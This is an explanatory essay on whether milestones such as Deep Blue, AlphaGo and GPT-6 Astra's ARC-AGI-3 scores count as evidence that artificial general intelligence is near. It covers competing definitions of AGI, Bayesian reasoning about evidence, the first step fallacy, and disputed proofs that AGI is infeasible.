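# Whether research milestones lead to artificial general intelligence

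## What it means for a milestone to lead to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Several leading AI companies aim to build one. There is no agreed way to measure how far off AGI is, so people tend to judge by milestones, which are specific, checkable achievements by an AI system, such as beating the world chess champion or reaching a set score on a test. After each milestone, some observers conclude that AGI is closer, and others question whether that follows.

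A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, a model released on September 3, 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI, ran it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. Astra scored 99.9% when the software around the model preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

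OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the current approach to AI, disagreed. He argued that good results on particular benchmarks do not by themselves show that a system has the general abilities expected of an intelligence comparable to a human's (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026). ARC Prize saw "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

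Marcus's objection would stand even if everyone accepted the 99.9% score without qualification, because it concerns whether the conclusion follows from the score. That depends on what one means by "AGI" and "leads to".

### Narrow and general systems

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It is the standard example of a narrow system, one that handles a single kind of task. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers then felt their colleagues had settled for mastering single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines. They took up the term AGI to recover that older goal. Deep Blue, one of the most famous milestones in the field, thus helped to popularize the idea of AGI largely because some researchers thought that work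 of its kind was not leading there. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to the AI researcher Shane Legg, who independently coined it in 2001.

Musser distinguishes breadth from level of skill in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Large language models are programs that learn from text how to continue it. The first ones were barely articulate, but they were general because a user could ask them for almost anything. A milestone usually records a high level of skill at one kind of task, while AGI also requires breadth.

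### Working definitions of AGI

Early descriptions of the goal included physical work. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease cars. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs while software got good at mathematics, and common definitions gradually stopped including physical work, as Mitchell notes in the same article. Most current definitions therefore refer to cognitive tasks, roughly those a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

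OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition ties AGI to paid work and requires independence as well as skill. It does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most".

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than general intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the phrase two meanings in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked. Under the first, machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Under the second, they outperform humans at every task. A system could meet the first definition and fall far short of the second. Forecast dates also vary widely with the choice of target. In a 2023 survey, the median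 researcher gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that even rewording a question about the same target can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, must eventually settle each of its questions, so it replaces the idea of AGI with conditions that somebody can check. It has a "weak" and a "strong" version, and some of the criteria include a robotics requirement. Sarma and colleagues judge that these criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, and that such narrower targets probably make the forecast dates earlier.

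Astra's results show how much the choice of definition matters. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its games are highly relevant by that standard, and the number of moves may matter more than the score: in the more favorable arrangement, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Under OpenAI's charter, the games count only so far as skill at them carries over to paid work, which the game scores do not establish. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists more relevant scores for that definition, including 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps, and 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks. Neither set of results comes close to settling whether Astra meets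 the survey definition, which covers every task. A result counts on a Metaculus question if it satisfies one of the listed conditions, whatever its relation to general intelligence.

Some definitions set the bar lower still. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said earlier in 2026 that AGI existed. As R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* recounts, he had in mind an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars which goes viral for a while and then fades. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. When Huang announced the arrival of AGI again after Astra's release, he gave no definition at all, and neither had Brockman, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before the launch, according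 to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. (Whether there is a threshold to cross at all, or only degrees of generality, is a further dispute.)

### Four claims in one phrase

Even with a definition fixed, "X leads to AGI" can mean at least four things:

- **Necessary:** no system could be an AGI without X.
- **Sufficient:** any system that achieves X is an AGI.
- **Causal:** X helps to bring AGI about, for instance as a component of the eventual system or as a tool for building it.
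- **Evidential:** X makes it more probable that AGI is near, whether or not X contributes anything to it.

The causal or the evidential claim holds without the other more often than one might expect. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm but does not cause it. Conversely, a piece of mathematics may prove essential to a machine built a century later, and so be one of its causes, even though it was a poor sign that the machine was close.

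Whether an AGI must be able to beat the world chess champion depends on the definition of AGI. If an AGI must outperform people at every task, it must beat even the best chess players. If it must only do most economically valuable work, it could draft contracts and run payrolls while playing chess badly. The answer also depends on whether the milestone is the ability to beat the champion or the event of a machine first doing so. Even if every AGI must be able to beat Kasparov, it does not follow that engineers first had to build a machine that could do only that. At most, Deep Blue showed that a machine could have one of the required abilities. That is some progress, but it reveals little about the remaining distance as long as nobody knows how many other abilities are required or which is hardest.

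Mastering chess is not sufficient for general intelligence, since Deep Blue beat the world champion and had no other abilities. The claim that mastering language is sufficient is harder to dismiss. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much broader capacity. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived on those grounds. An obvious objection is that some people with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics and play chess, which suggests that language and general reasoning are separate faculties. Agüera y Arcas accepts this for humans but replies that language models show no such clean separation. He may be wrong, but he does give a reason why mastering language should bring other abilities with it.

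Chess probably did lead toward general intelligence in the causal sense, with qualifications. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, points out in the Scientific American article that many "narrow" goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Her remark is about game-playing research as a whole and does not identify what, if anything, later systems took from Deep Blue. A milestone might contribute a method, or only the money and talent that a famous victory attracts.

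A milestone's strength as evidence that AGI is near depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the milestone is if AGI is near than if it is far off. Suppose that in 1997 one person thought AGI was ten years away and another thought it was a hundred. If both expected engineers to build a champion chess machine around that time, because a dedicated machine could do the job without general intelligence, then the ratio is about one, and Deep Blue's win gives neither of them a reason to change their estimate. Someone who believed that only a machine with humanlike thought could play at that level would have assigned a much higher ratio and been badly misled. How strongly the win counts as evidence therefore depends on what one believes about how a machine could achieve it.

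Once the four claims are separated, the two sides of the argument over Astra seem to disagree less directly. ARC Prize makes something close to a necessity claim when it writes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions, which Astra, at 62.7%, has not yet done. Like Marcus, ARC Prize denies that solving it would be sufficient, in its case because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals that do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. But someone who treats the score only as a sign that AGI is nearer can accept everything Marcus says about benchmarks, because a result can make a conclusion more likely without coming close to proving it. Rebutting this weaker claim requires arguing that such a score was about equally likely whether AGI is near or far.

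### How developers build current systems

Deep Blue was narrow because its engineers built it only to play chess. Today's leading systems are developed differently, and the same model that plays ARC Prize's games can also fill out a tax return. The simplest reason for discounting chess as a milestone toward general intelligence therefore does not apply to them.

The process begins with pre-training. Mechanically, a language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During pre-training, software feeds the model passages of text, and the model computes a probability for each possible next word. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Predicting the next word is as specific a task as chess, but doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the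 world. Agüera y Arcas bases his argument on this. OpenAI told reporters that its largest training run so far, the one behind Astra, used more than 100,000 processors.

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a procedure scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful kinds of attempts more likely. Brockman told an interviewer that in this stage the model tries out ideas and learns from its mistakes, and that better pre-training speeds it up because the model needs to make fewer mistakes. OpenAI also says that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. This is a small example of the causal claim that one system serves as a tool for building the next.

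Developers can also use more computation when somebody runs the finished model. The model then writes out more intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts, but its parameters don't change. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, and under the standard conditions the score rose from 17.5% at "low" to 38.6% at "medium", 54.8% at "high" and 62.7% at the maximum. The setting with no extra reasoning was an exception to this trend, scoring 35.2%, twice as much as "low". The maximum setting was also the cheapest of the six, at about $26,000, compared with nearly $50,000 for the setting with no extra reasoning.

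All of this made much less difference in the arrangement that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, where every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. There the gain came mostly from the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Such a score therefore measures the combination of a model, an effort setting and a harness. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test such systems as a whole, though they admit this is awkward because it is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

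## The objection that no theory connects milestones to general intelligence

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are facts about one existing system. A forecast that AGI is near is a claim about a system that, on most definitions, nobody has built yet. Many critics hold that nothing yet known connects the two. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A milestone supports a forecast that AGI is near only if there is reason to think that the milestone lies on the path to AGI.
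2. Such a reason requires a theory of what AGI needs.
3. There is no such theory.
4. Therefore, milestones do not support the forecast.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. To meet the argument's standard, one would need a linking theory, which is an account of what general intelligence requires, or how it arises, that implies a given milestone brings general intelligence closer.

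The conclusion is only about evidence, so someone could accept it and still believe, on other grounds, that AGI will arrive next year. Several of the best-known critics also claim that AGI is remote or impossible, but that claim requires further premises.

### The first step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized AI researchers for treating limited early success as a sign that they would eventually succeed. He called this mistake the "first step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the best-known critic of AI, adopted the term and wrote a short history of the fallacy in 2012. Dreyfus argued that calling a program a first step assumes that there is a successful last step. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the early optimism to believing that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing.

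Dreyfus could accept that programs were improving. He argued that a serious obstacle might still lie ahead, and that success with the early problems doesn't reveal whether one does. He also had a particular obstacle in mind, since he thought the researchers of the 1960s had doomed their project by trying to build minds out of features, rules and representations. His logical point applies to current systems as it stands, but this diagnosis needs further argument, because developers now mostly let training find the patterns a system uses.

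Melanie Mitchell revived this objection in 2021. She listed four fallacies that lead people to underestimate how hard AI is. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People who believe this will count any improvement as progress toward general intelligence, however specialized the program. Her objection to the continuum can be partly tested, since researchers can check whether different abilities improve together.

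In a more recent version of the objection, Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a system can pass a test by a general method or by one that works only on that test. Inferring the general method from a pass affirms the consequent: a system with general intelligence would pass, this system passed, so it has general intelligence. Roitblat gives the example of missing cookies, where knowing that they are gone is not enough to tell who took them.

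The objection is right that a score can't prove general intelligence, but a score can still be evidence of it. Similarly, if a cookie jar with a screw lid is empty, that is evidence that the child took the cookies rather than the dog, though not proof.

Roitblat also argues that progress toward AGI may not be gradual, and this argument is harder to answer. He illustrates it with a puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners, both red, are cut from a checkerboard, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. The solver could try arrangements for days, since a full board allows more than 12 million, and be no nearer to an answer. Then the solver notices that every domino covers one red and one black square, and that the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the task is impossible. No number of partial coverings would have shown this.

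Roitblat suggests that general intelligence may depend on insights of this kind that nobody has had yet. If so, there might be no halfway stage for a benchmark to detect. This is possible, but it is less reassuring than it may seem, because he also says that the remaining step may be small once someone has those insights.

### A linking theory that existed: nuclear fission

Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because physicists did have a theory that connected their early results to the final device. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases further neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If there are N₀ neutrons at the start, then after n generations there are

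N = N₀ × kⁿ

Whether the chain reaction grows or dies out depends on whether k is above or below one. After a hundred generations, the number of neutrons would be about seven times its starting value with k = 1.02 and about 13% of it with k = 0.98. After a single generation, the two materials would look almost the same.

Physicists could estimate k long before they had a working reactor. In 1941 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University stacked uranium and graphite into a pile and found that k would be only 0.87, even in a pile of unlimited size. The reaction died out, so the pile failed as a milestone, but it gave Fermi very good evidence. He now knew that he had to raise k by a little more than 0.13, and he knew from the theory to look for the gain in purer materials and a better arrangement of them. In December 1942, in Chicago, his group pushed k just past one and the reaction sustained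 itself.

A bomb needs a compact piece of fissile metal in which k is well above one. If the neutrons double with each generation, about eighty generations are enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium. But k governs both the pile and the bomb, so a measurement on one was informative about the other.

Nobody has an equation that relates a score such as 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 to AGI. Nobody knows which quantity would have to cross which threshold, or whether there is a threshold, though arguments about AI systems that speed up AI research do involve a condition resembling k > 1. A low score does not show how much remains to be gained in the way that k = 0.87 did for the nuclear chain reaction.

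However, the theory did not make experts agree at first. In 1939 Fermi, who was as well placed to judge as anyone, considered a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when a colleague pressed him for a number he said about ten percent. Leo Szilard, who had thought of chain reactions in 1933, took the prospect much more seriously. Both men accepted the same account of how such a reaction would work, but neither knew the value of k. The theory showed that they could settle their disagreement by measuring k, but until they did, people who accepted the theory could still hold very different opinions.

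How much theory the objector may reasonably demand depends on whether a claim is about likelihood or timing. The discovery of fission was itself a milestone, and it gave physicists good reason to think an atomic bomb more likely than before, although none of them yet knew whether each fission could cause more than one further fission on average. Their partial theory was enough to support that judgment, but not to predict when a bomb would be built.

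### Whether evidence requires a theory

The premise that a milestone must lie on the path to AGI is too strict, because a milestone can be evidence without being a cause, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm. A milestone might result from something else that brings AGI nearer, such as a growing supply of money and computing power. The objector can repair the premise by asking instead for a reason to think that the likelihood ratio is above one. The objection keeps most of its force, since someone still has to supply that reason.

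The more important premise is that the reason must come from a theory of what AGI needs. This is false as a general rule, because evidence can be purely statistical. People in other fields have often relied on a long record of past cases instead. Sailors used the barometer before meteorologists could explain storms, and harbor towns used tide tables before Newton explained the tides by gravity.

The objector's strong answer is that AGI has no past cases. A tide table records actual tides, but no one can count how often a victory at chess, or a certain score on ARC-AGI-3, came ten years before AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and is not a skeptic about AGI, made the same point in 2017, after the program AlphaGo had defeated the best human Go players. He wrote that if we had watched a thousand Earths go through similar events, we might have found that a champion Go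 program reliably comes ten years before AGI. We have watched only one Earth, and it has not yet reached AGI.

A defender of milestones can appeal to regularities that have a track record. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points to scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation. They have held over many orders of magnitude, and developers use them to predict the outcome of a training run before paying for it, without any deep theory of intelligence. But Nguyen adds that most such regularities in deep learning hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which works the same way on the surface of the Earth and at the distance of the Moon.

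That limitation affects forecasts of AGI more than forecasts of the next model. Someone who extrapolates a curve to a lower error or a higher score must still explain why that result would amount to general intelligence, and the explanation is itself a minimal theory linking the measurement to AGI. Statistical evidence can therefore support a forecast of the measured quantity without a theory, but the objection still applies to the inference from that quantity to AGI.

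Knowing how a system achieved its result also provides evidence that falls between a bare statistical record and a full theory. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that specialized techniques could win at chess. AlphaGo seemed to him to rely on fairly general learning methods applied to Go, and it changed his expectations. He drew this distinction without a theory of general intelligence. He needed only to assume that AGI will rely on methods that work across many problems.

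One can dispute that assumption, but it is quite weak. If it is acceptable, we never needed a theory of what AGI requires, only a defensible assumption about what it requires or how it might come about. The objector then has to claim that no such assumption exists, which is much harder to defend than the claim that no theory exists. The objector can still complain that public reactions to milestones are often large, while weak assumptions justify only small changes of mind.

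### Whether AGI needs a theory of intelligence

Few researchers would claim that an established theory of general intelligence exists. Roitblat notes that a 2007 literature survey found some seventy definitions of intelligence, and he finds no plausible theory of general intelligence to go with them. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, writes that AI systems have remarkable capabilities that their makers only partly understand. A working system is also not a theory of how it works. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, accuses the field of AI of a history of mistaking its artifacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds.

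Some hypotheses, however, would link milestones to general intelligence if they were true. Nguyen mentions two that have prominent supporters. One is that more computing power may be largely sufficient for increasingly general capabilities. The other is that intelligence consists mostly in optimizing for a suitably chosen reward. No such theory has been confirmed, but forecasters routinely assign probabilities to conjectures. Someone who gives the first hypothesis a 30% chance has a reason to treat certain milestones as progress, discounted accordingly.

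Some people go further and conclude from the lack of a confirmed theory that AGI itself must wait for one. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that AGI is "fundamentally theory limited". It rejects the view that large neural networks and large datasets were the fundamental breakthroughs and that only minor ideas are missing. If so, higher scores from bigger models would be poor evidence that AGI is near, and the milestones to watch for would be conceptual advances. The paper proposes studying how a system's errors change, how much it can represent, and how well it can make conjectures and criticize them. Its stated aim is to provide definitions and arguments for a future theory, so it does not yet have a theory that would show that AGI is theory limited.

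A standard reply is that a process can succeed before anyone has a theory of it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of their efficiency, in 1824. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any theory. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I* itself assumes that humans have general intelligence and that other instances are possible in principle. Nguyen thinks current AI may follow the same pattern. Developers measure performance and keep whatever improves it, and they can do this without knowing why a method works. He writes that if the hypotheses about computing power and reward are right, AGI may depend less on a rigorous theory than on "arranging the conditions for it to arise".

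This is a good reply to the claim that AGI cannot arrive without a theory, but a poor one to the claim that nobody can forecast AGI without one. If anything, it supports the second claim, because people who work by trial and error usually can't tell how many trials they have left. The builders of steam engines could at least measure success directly, by the amount of water pumped per bushel of coal, whereas AI developers use benchmarks that stand in for the real goal. Evolution is an even less encouraging precedent for forecasters, since it took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to humans, and an observer would have had great difficulty telling which animals were milestones.

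Nguyen sees a critical bottleneck in the lack of an operational definition of AGI that ties the term to objectively measurable performance. With a good measure, he suggests, the field might make progress toward AGI without a comprehensive theory. Such a measure might also let forecasters do something closer to what Fermi did with 0.87. But a good measure has to capture general intelligence, and judging whether it does still requires some theory, though less than a comprehensive one.

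### Ignorance in both directions

The best-known reply to skeptics is Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that to know AGI is decades away, a person would have to know what is missing and how hard each missing piece is to obtain. If there is no theory of general intelligence, nobody knows this. Skeptics therefore contradict themselves when they conclude that general intelligence must be a long way off because we have no idea what it requires.

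Yudkowsky supported the argument with cases in which experts were wrong about their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fermi doubted that uranium could sustain a fission chain reaction, and three years later his own reactor did it. Yudkowsky argued that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two.

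He also described a conference panel at which most of the eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve. The best programs at the time scored 50 to 60%. By early 2025, Roitblat had counted ten models that scored above 85% on Winogrande, a later test based on the same idea.

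The silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. The question was unusual and hard to answer on the spot, especially in front of people who might take the answer as a challenge. A person can also have reasonable views about the long run without being able to list what will still be impossible in two years, much as a climate scientist can project warming over a century without knowing next month's weather. The historical cases include only pessimists who turned out to be wrong, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also called flight distant when it really was distant.

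Still, his central argument succeeds against anyone who relies on ignorance alone to conclude confidently that AGI is remote. Dreyfus came close to this in 2012, when he inferred from the lack of evidence for progress that AI might not be possible at all. Roitblat's argument is more defensible. He says current and foreseeable models cannot achieve AGI because people do most of the work for them. He lists seventeen human contributions to a model's success, including the training data, the network's design, the choice of problems and the feedback, and only one by the machine, which adjusts its parameters. A general intelligence would have to frame problems for itself.

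But this list is a partial account of what AGI needs, and Roitblat uses it to judge existing systems. If he can do that, an optimist can use the same list to count progress whenever a machine takes over one of the items. One possible example is the significant role that OpenAI says other models played in supervising Astra's training, though this would be modest progress, since people at OpenAI presumably still decided what the supervision was for.

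The laws of probability impose a further symmetry. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI within ten years a 20% chance and thinks a particular milestone is as likely as not to occur this year. The probability now must equal the average of the probabilities after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each is:

P(AGI soon) = P(success) × P(AGI soon, given success) + P(failure) × P(AGI soon, given failure)

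If a skeptic gives AGI a 20% chance and a milestone a 50% chance, and failure to reach the milestone would lower the AGI estimate to 15%, then success has to raise it to 25%. A critic who treats every disappointing model as a sign that AGI is far away cannot consistently say that impressive models are no evidence at all. But the two shifts need not be the same size. If the skeptic was 95% sure that the milestone would occur, and failure would have cut the estimate to 10%, then success raises it only to about 20.5%. So a skeptic can reasonably leave the estimate almost unchanged after an achievement, provided they really did expect it.

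None of this implies that AGI is near. Yudkowsky agrees with much of the original objection, and expected that after each new breakthrough it would be just as hard to say how many more were needed. Symmetric ignorance also doesn't imply even odds for any particular date. Someone with no information who spread their expectations evenly over the next hundred years would give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the next five. That is far too low to call AGI imminent, but it shouldn't be ignored if the consequences are large.

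### Claims that AGI is impossible or infeasible

Some critics believe they have the missing theory and that it shows milestones do not lead to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping claim, arguing in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They regard human beings as complex systems whose behavior no model can capture, with or without a computer. They add that an intelligent agent must cope with open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, in which past averages are an unreliable guide to the future. They dismiss rising benchmark scores as products of contaminated training data, flawed tests and strategic optimization. But people cope with open-ended environments without a complete model of them or of one another, so Landgrebe and Smith need to show that a machine requires such a model even though a person does not.

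Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a narrower claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and hence that a machine could in principle reproduce it, but they claim to prove that learning from data cannot feasibly produce such a machine.

Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, and can use any method of machine learning, including those not yet invented. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, whose behavior is roughly human. The formal requirement is surprisingly mild:

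Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, Bₛ is the set of behaviors that would be humanlike in that situation, and B is the set of all behaviors. The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behavior would be humanlike. The program has to do better than chance by a margin ε(n), where n measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with some non-negligible probability.

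The proof shows that a fast solution to this problem would also solve another that is known to be intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow out of all proportion to its size. The other problem starts with strings of zeros and ones, each labelled zero or one. The task is to find out whether some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method of learning, she could run it on the strings, and if it produced a program that beat chance, the labels would have to be predictable. But there is no fast way to settle the question, so her method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are at best "decoys".

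The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy disputes the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy first shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machine learning can already do. Every step of the proof still holds if human behavior is replaced with the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a famous collection of images, yet neural networks have learned to label those photographs. The reasoning would even rule out learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which is trivial.

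He then traces the error to a mismatch between the informal description, where Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human behavior, and the proof, where her method has to work on examples from any source that an efficient process could generate. Such sources include cryptographic functions, which are designed to be impossible to predict from examples. Human behavior has far more structure. Chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof establishes that no method can efficiently learn everything that is efficiently computable, which computer scientists already knew. This result would apply to people only if human behavior were among the hard cases, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that it is.

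One could try to repair the proof by arguing that humans can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behavior contains the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have little working memory and use pen and paper for long procedures. If the written steps are part of the data, the learning problem may become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn them easily because their built-in tendencies suit images. Perhaps no set of tendencies suits human behavior in general, but no one has proved that.

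Even a repaired proof would not settle whether AGI is feasible, for two reasons. Such proofs show how the required resources grow as situations become more complex, but they do not show whether those requirements are already prohibitive for the situations people meet. The proof would also cover only humanlike behavior learned from examples of human behavior. An AGI would not have to behave like a person, and developers already use reinforcement learning to train systems on more than human examples.

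Guerzhoy does not claim that human behavior can be learned efficiently or that the proof is beyond repair. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is "inevitable".

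## What passing a test shows, from chess to ARC-AGI

Roitblat points out that a system can pass a test without having the general ability that the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after its construct validity. When a machine becomes the first to pass a famous test, people learn about both the machine and the test, but they can't determine from the score alone how much they have learned about each.

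Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Let H be the hypothesis that current methods will lead to AGI within ten years, and let E be an observation, such as a passed test. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the probability that H is true and E happens, and the bottom is the probability that E happens at all.

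### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a person gives H a 10% chance and is waiting for the results of a new test. A system might pass by a general method that also works on many unrelated problems, or by a narrow method that works only on this test, or every system might fail.

| What happens | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of H |
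|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general method passes | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 61% |
| A narrow method passes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 8% |
| No system passes | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| A system passes, method unknown | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 25% |

For a general pass, the top of the fraction is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 and the bottom is 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.115, so the estimate rises from 10% to 61%. A narrow pass lowers the estimate slightly, from 10% to 8%, because a general method would probably have passed the test if current methods were good enough to reach AGI within ten years.

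Someone who reads only the headline knows that a system passed but not how, and should raise the estimate to 25%. That figure is the average of 61% for a general method and 8% for a shortcut, weighted by the chance that the method was general, which is only about 32%. In this example, an unexplained pass makes AGI more probable, even though the test most likely had a shortcut. Learning the method afterward changes the estimate more than the news of the pass did, whichever method the system used.

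The 61% depends heavily on the figure of 0.05. A skeptic who thinks that fairly general methods often get far and then stall might use 0.20 instead, and then even a general pass raises the probability of H only to 28%. Assumptions about what AGI needs enter the calculation through this figure.

### Chess and Go

Deep Blue's method was publicly known. The machine listed its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, examining about 200 million positions a second. Where it stopped looking ahead, it scored the position with a formula that added up features such as the pieces left on the board and king safety. IBM's engineers and their grandmaster advisers had chosen and tuned much of this formula by hand. The program then worked backward, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the move that guaranteed the best score.

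Deep Blue's method is useful for chess and similar games and for little else, so its win over Kasparov showed only a narrow ability. Many people had expected that only a general method could succeed. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote that chess involves planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet replies that this is true of people, who can use those general abilities to learn chess, but that a machine can play chess without them. He writes that after Kasparov lost, researchers found they had learned how to build a chess machine but not much about human thought.

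AlphaGo is harder to classify. Go has many more possible moves per turn than chess, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring its positions. DeepMind's researchers trained neural networks to do the scoring, first on the games of strong human players and then by having the program play against itself. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. AlphaZero, its 2017 successor, learned without human games, starting from the rules and random play. The same learning procedure produced superhuman programs for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

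The best evidence that this method was fairly general is that it worked in three games, rather than its strength in any one of them. Even so, AlphaZero had to be trained separately for each game, and the network that played chess could not play Go. Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. In these terms, Deep Blue was a skill program, and the intelligence that produced it belonged to IBM's engineers. With AlphaZero, a learning procedure took over part of the engineers' role, though only for board games.

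The procedure also relied on conditions that are rare outside games. A computer could simulate every match perfectly, the rules determined who had won, and AlphaZero could practice for tens of millions of games. Chollet argues that unlimited practice lets developers increase a program's skill without making it any more general. He imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has met and, in a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With enough stored examples, it could master any video game while having almost no ability to handle anything unfamiliar. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top professionals, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

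In 2019 Chollet knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games, but such uses have since appeared. In 2022, for example, DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices. A method can thus prove more general than it looked when it first succeeded, which is a reason to treat the label "narrow" as provisional.

### The complaint about moving goalposts

Defenders of milestones often complain that skeptics raise the standard for intelligence each time a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described critics who responded to each new success, from playing good checkers to solving simple problems, by saying "that's not thinking".

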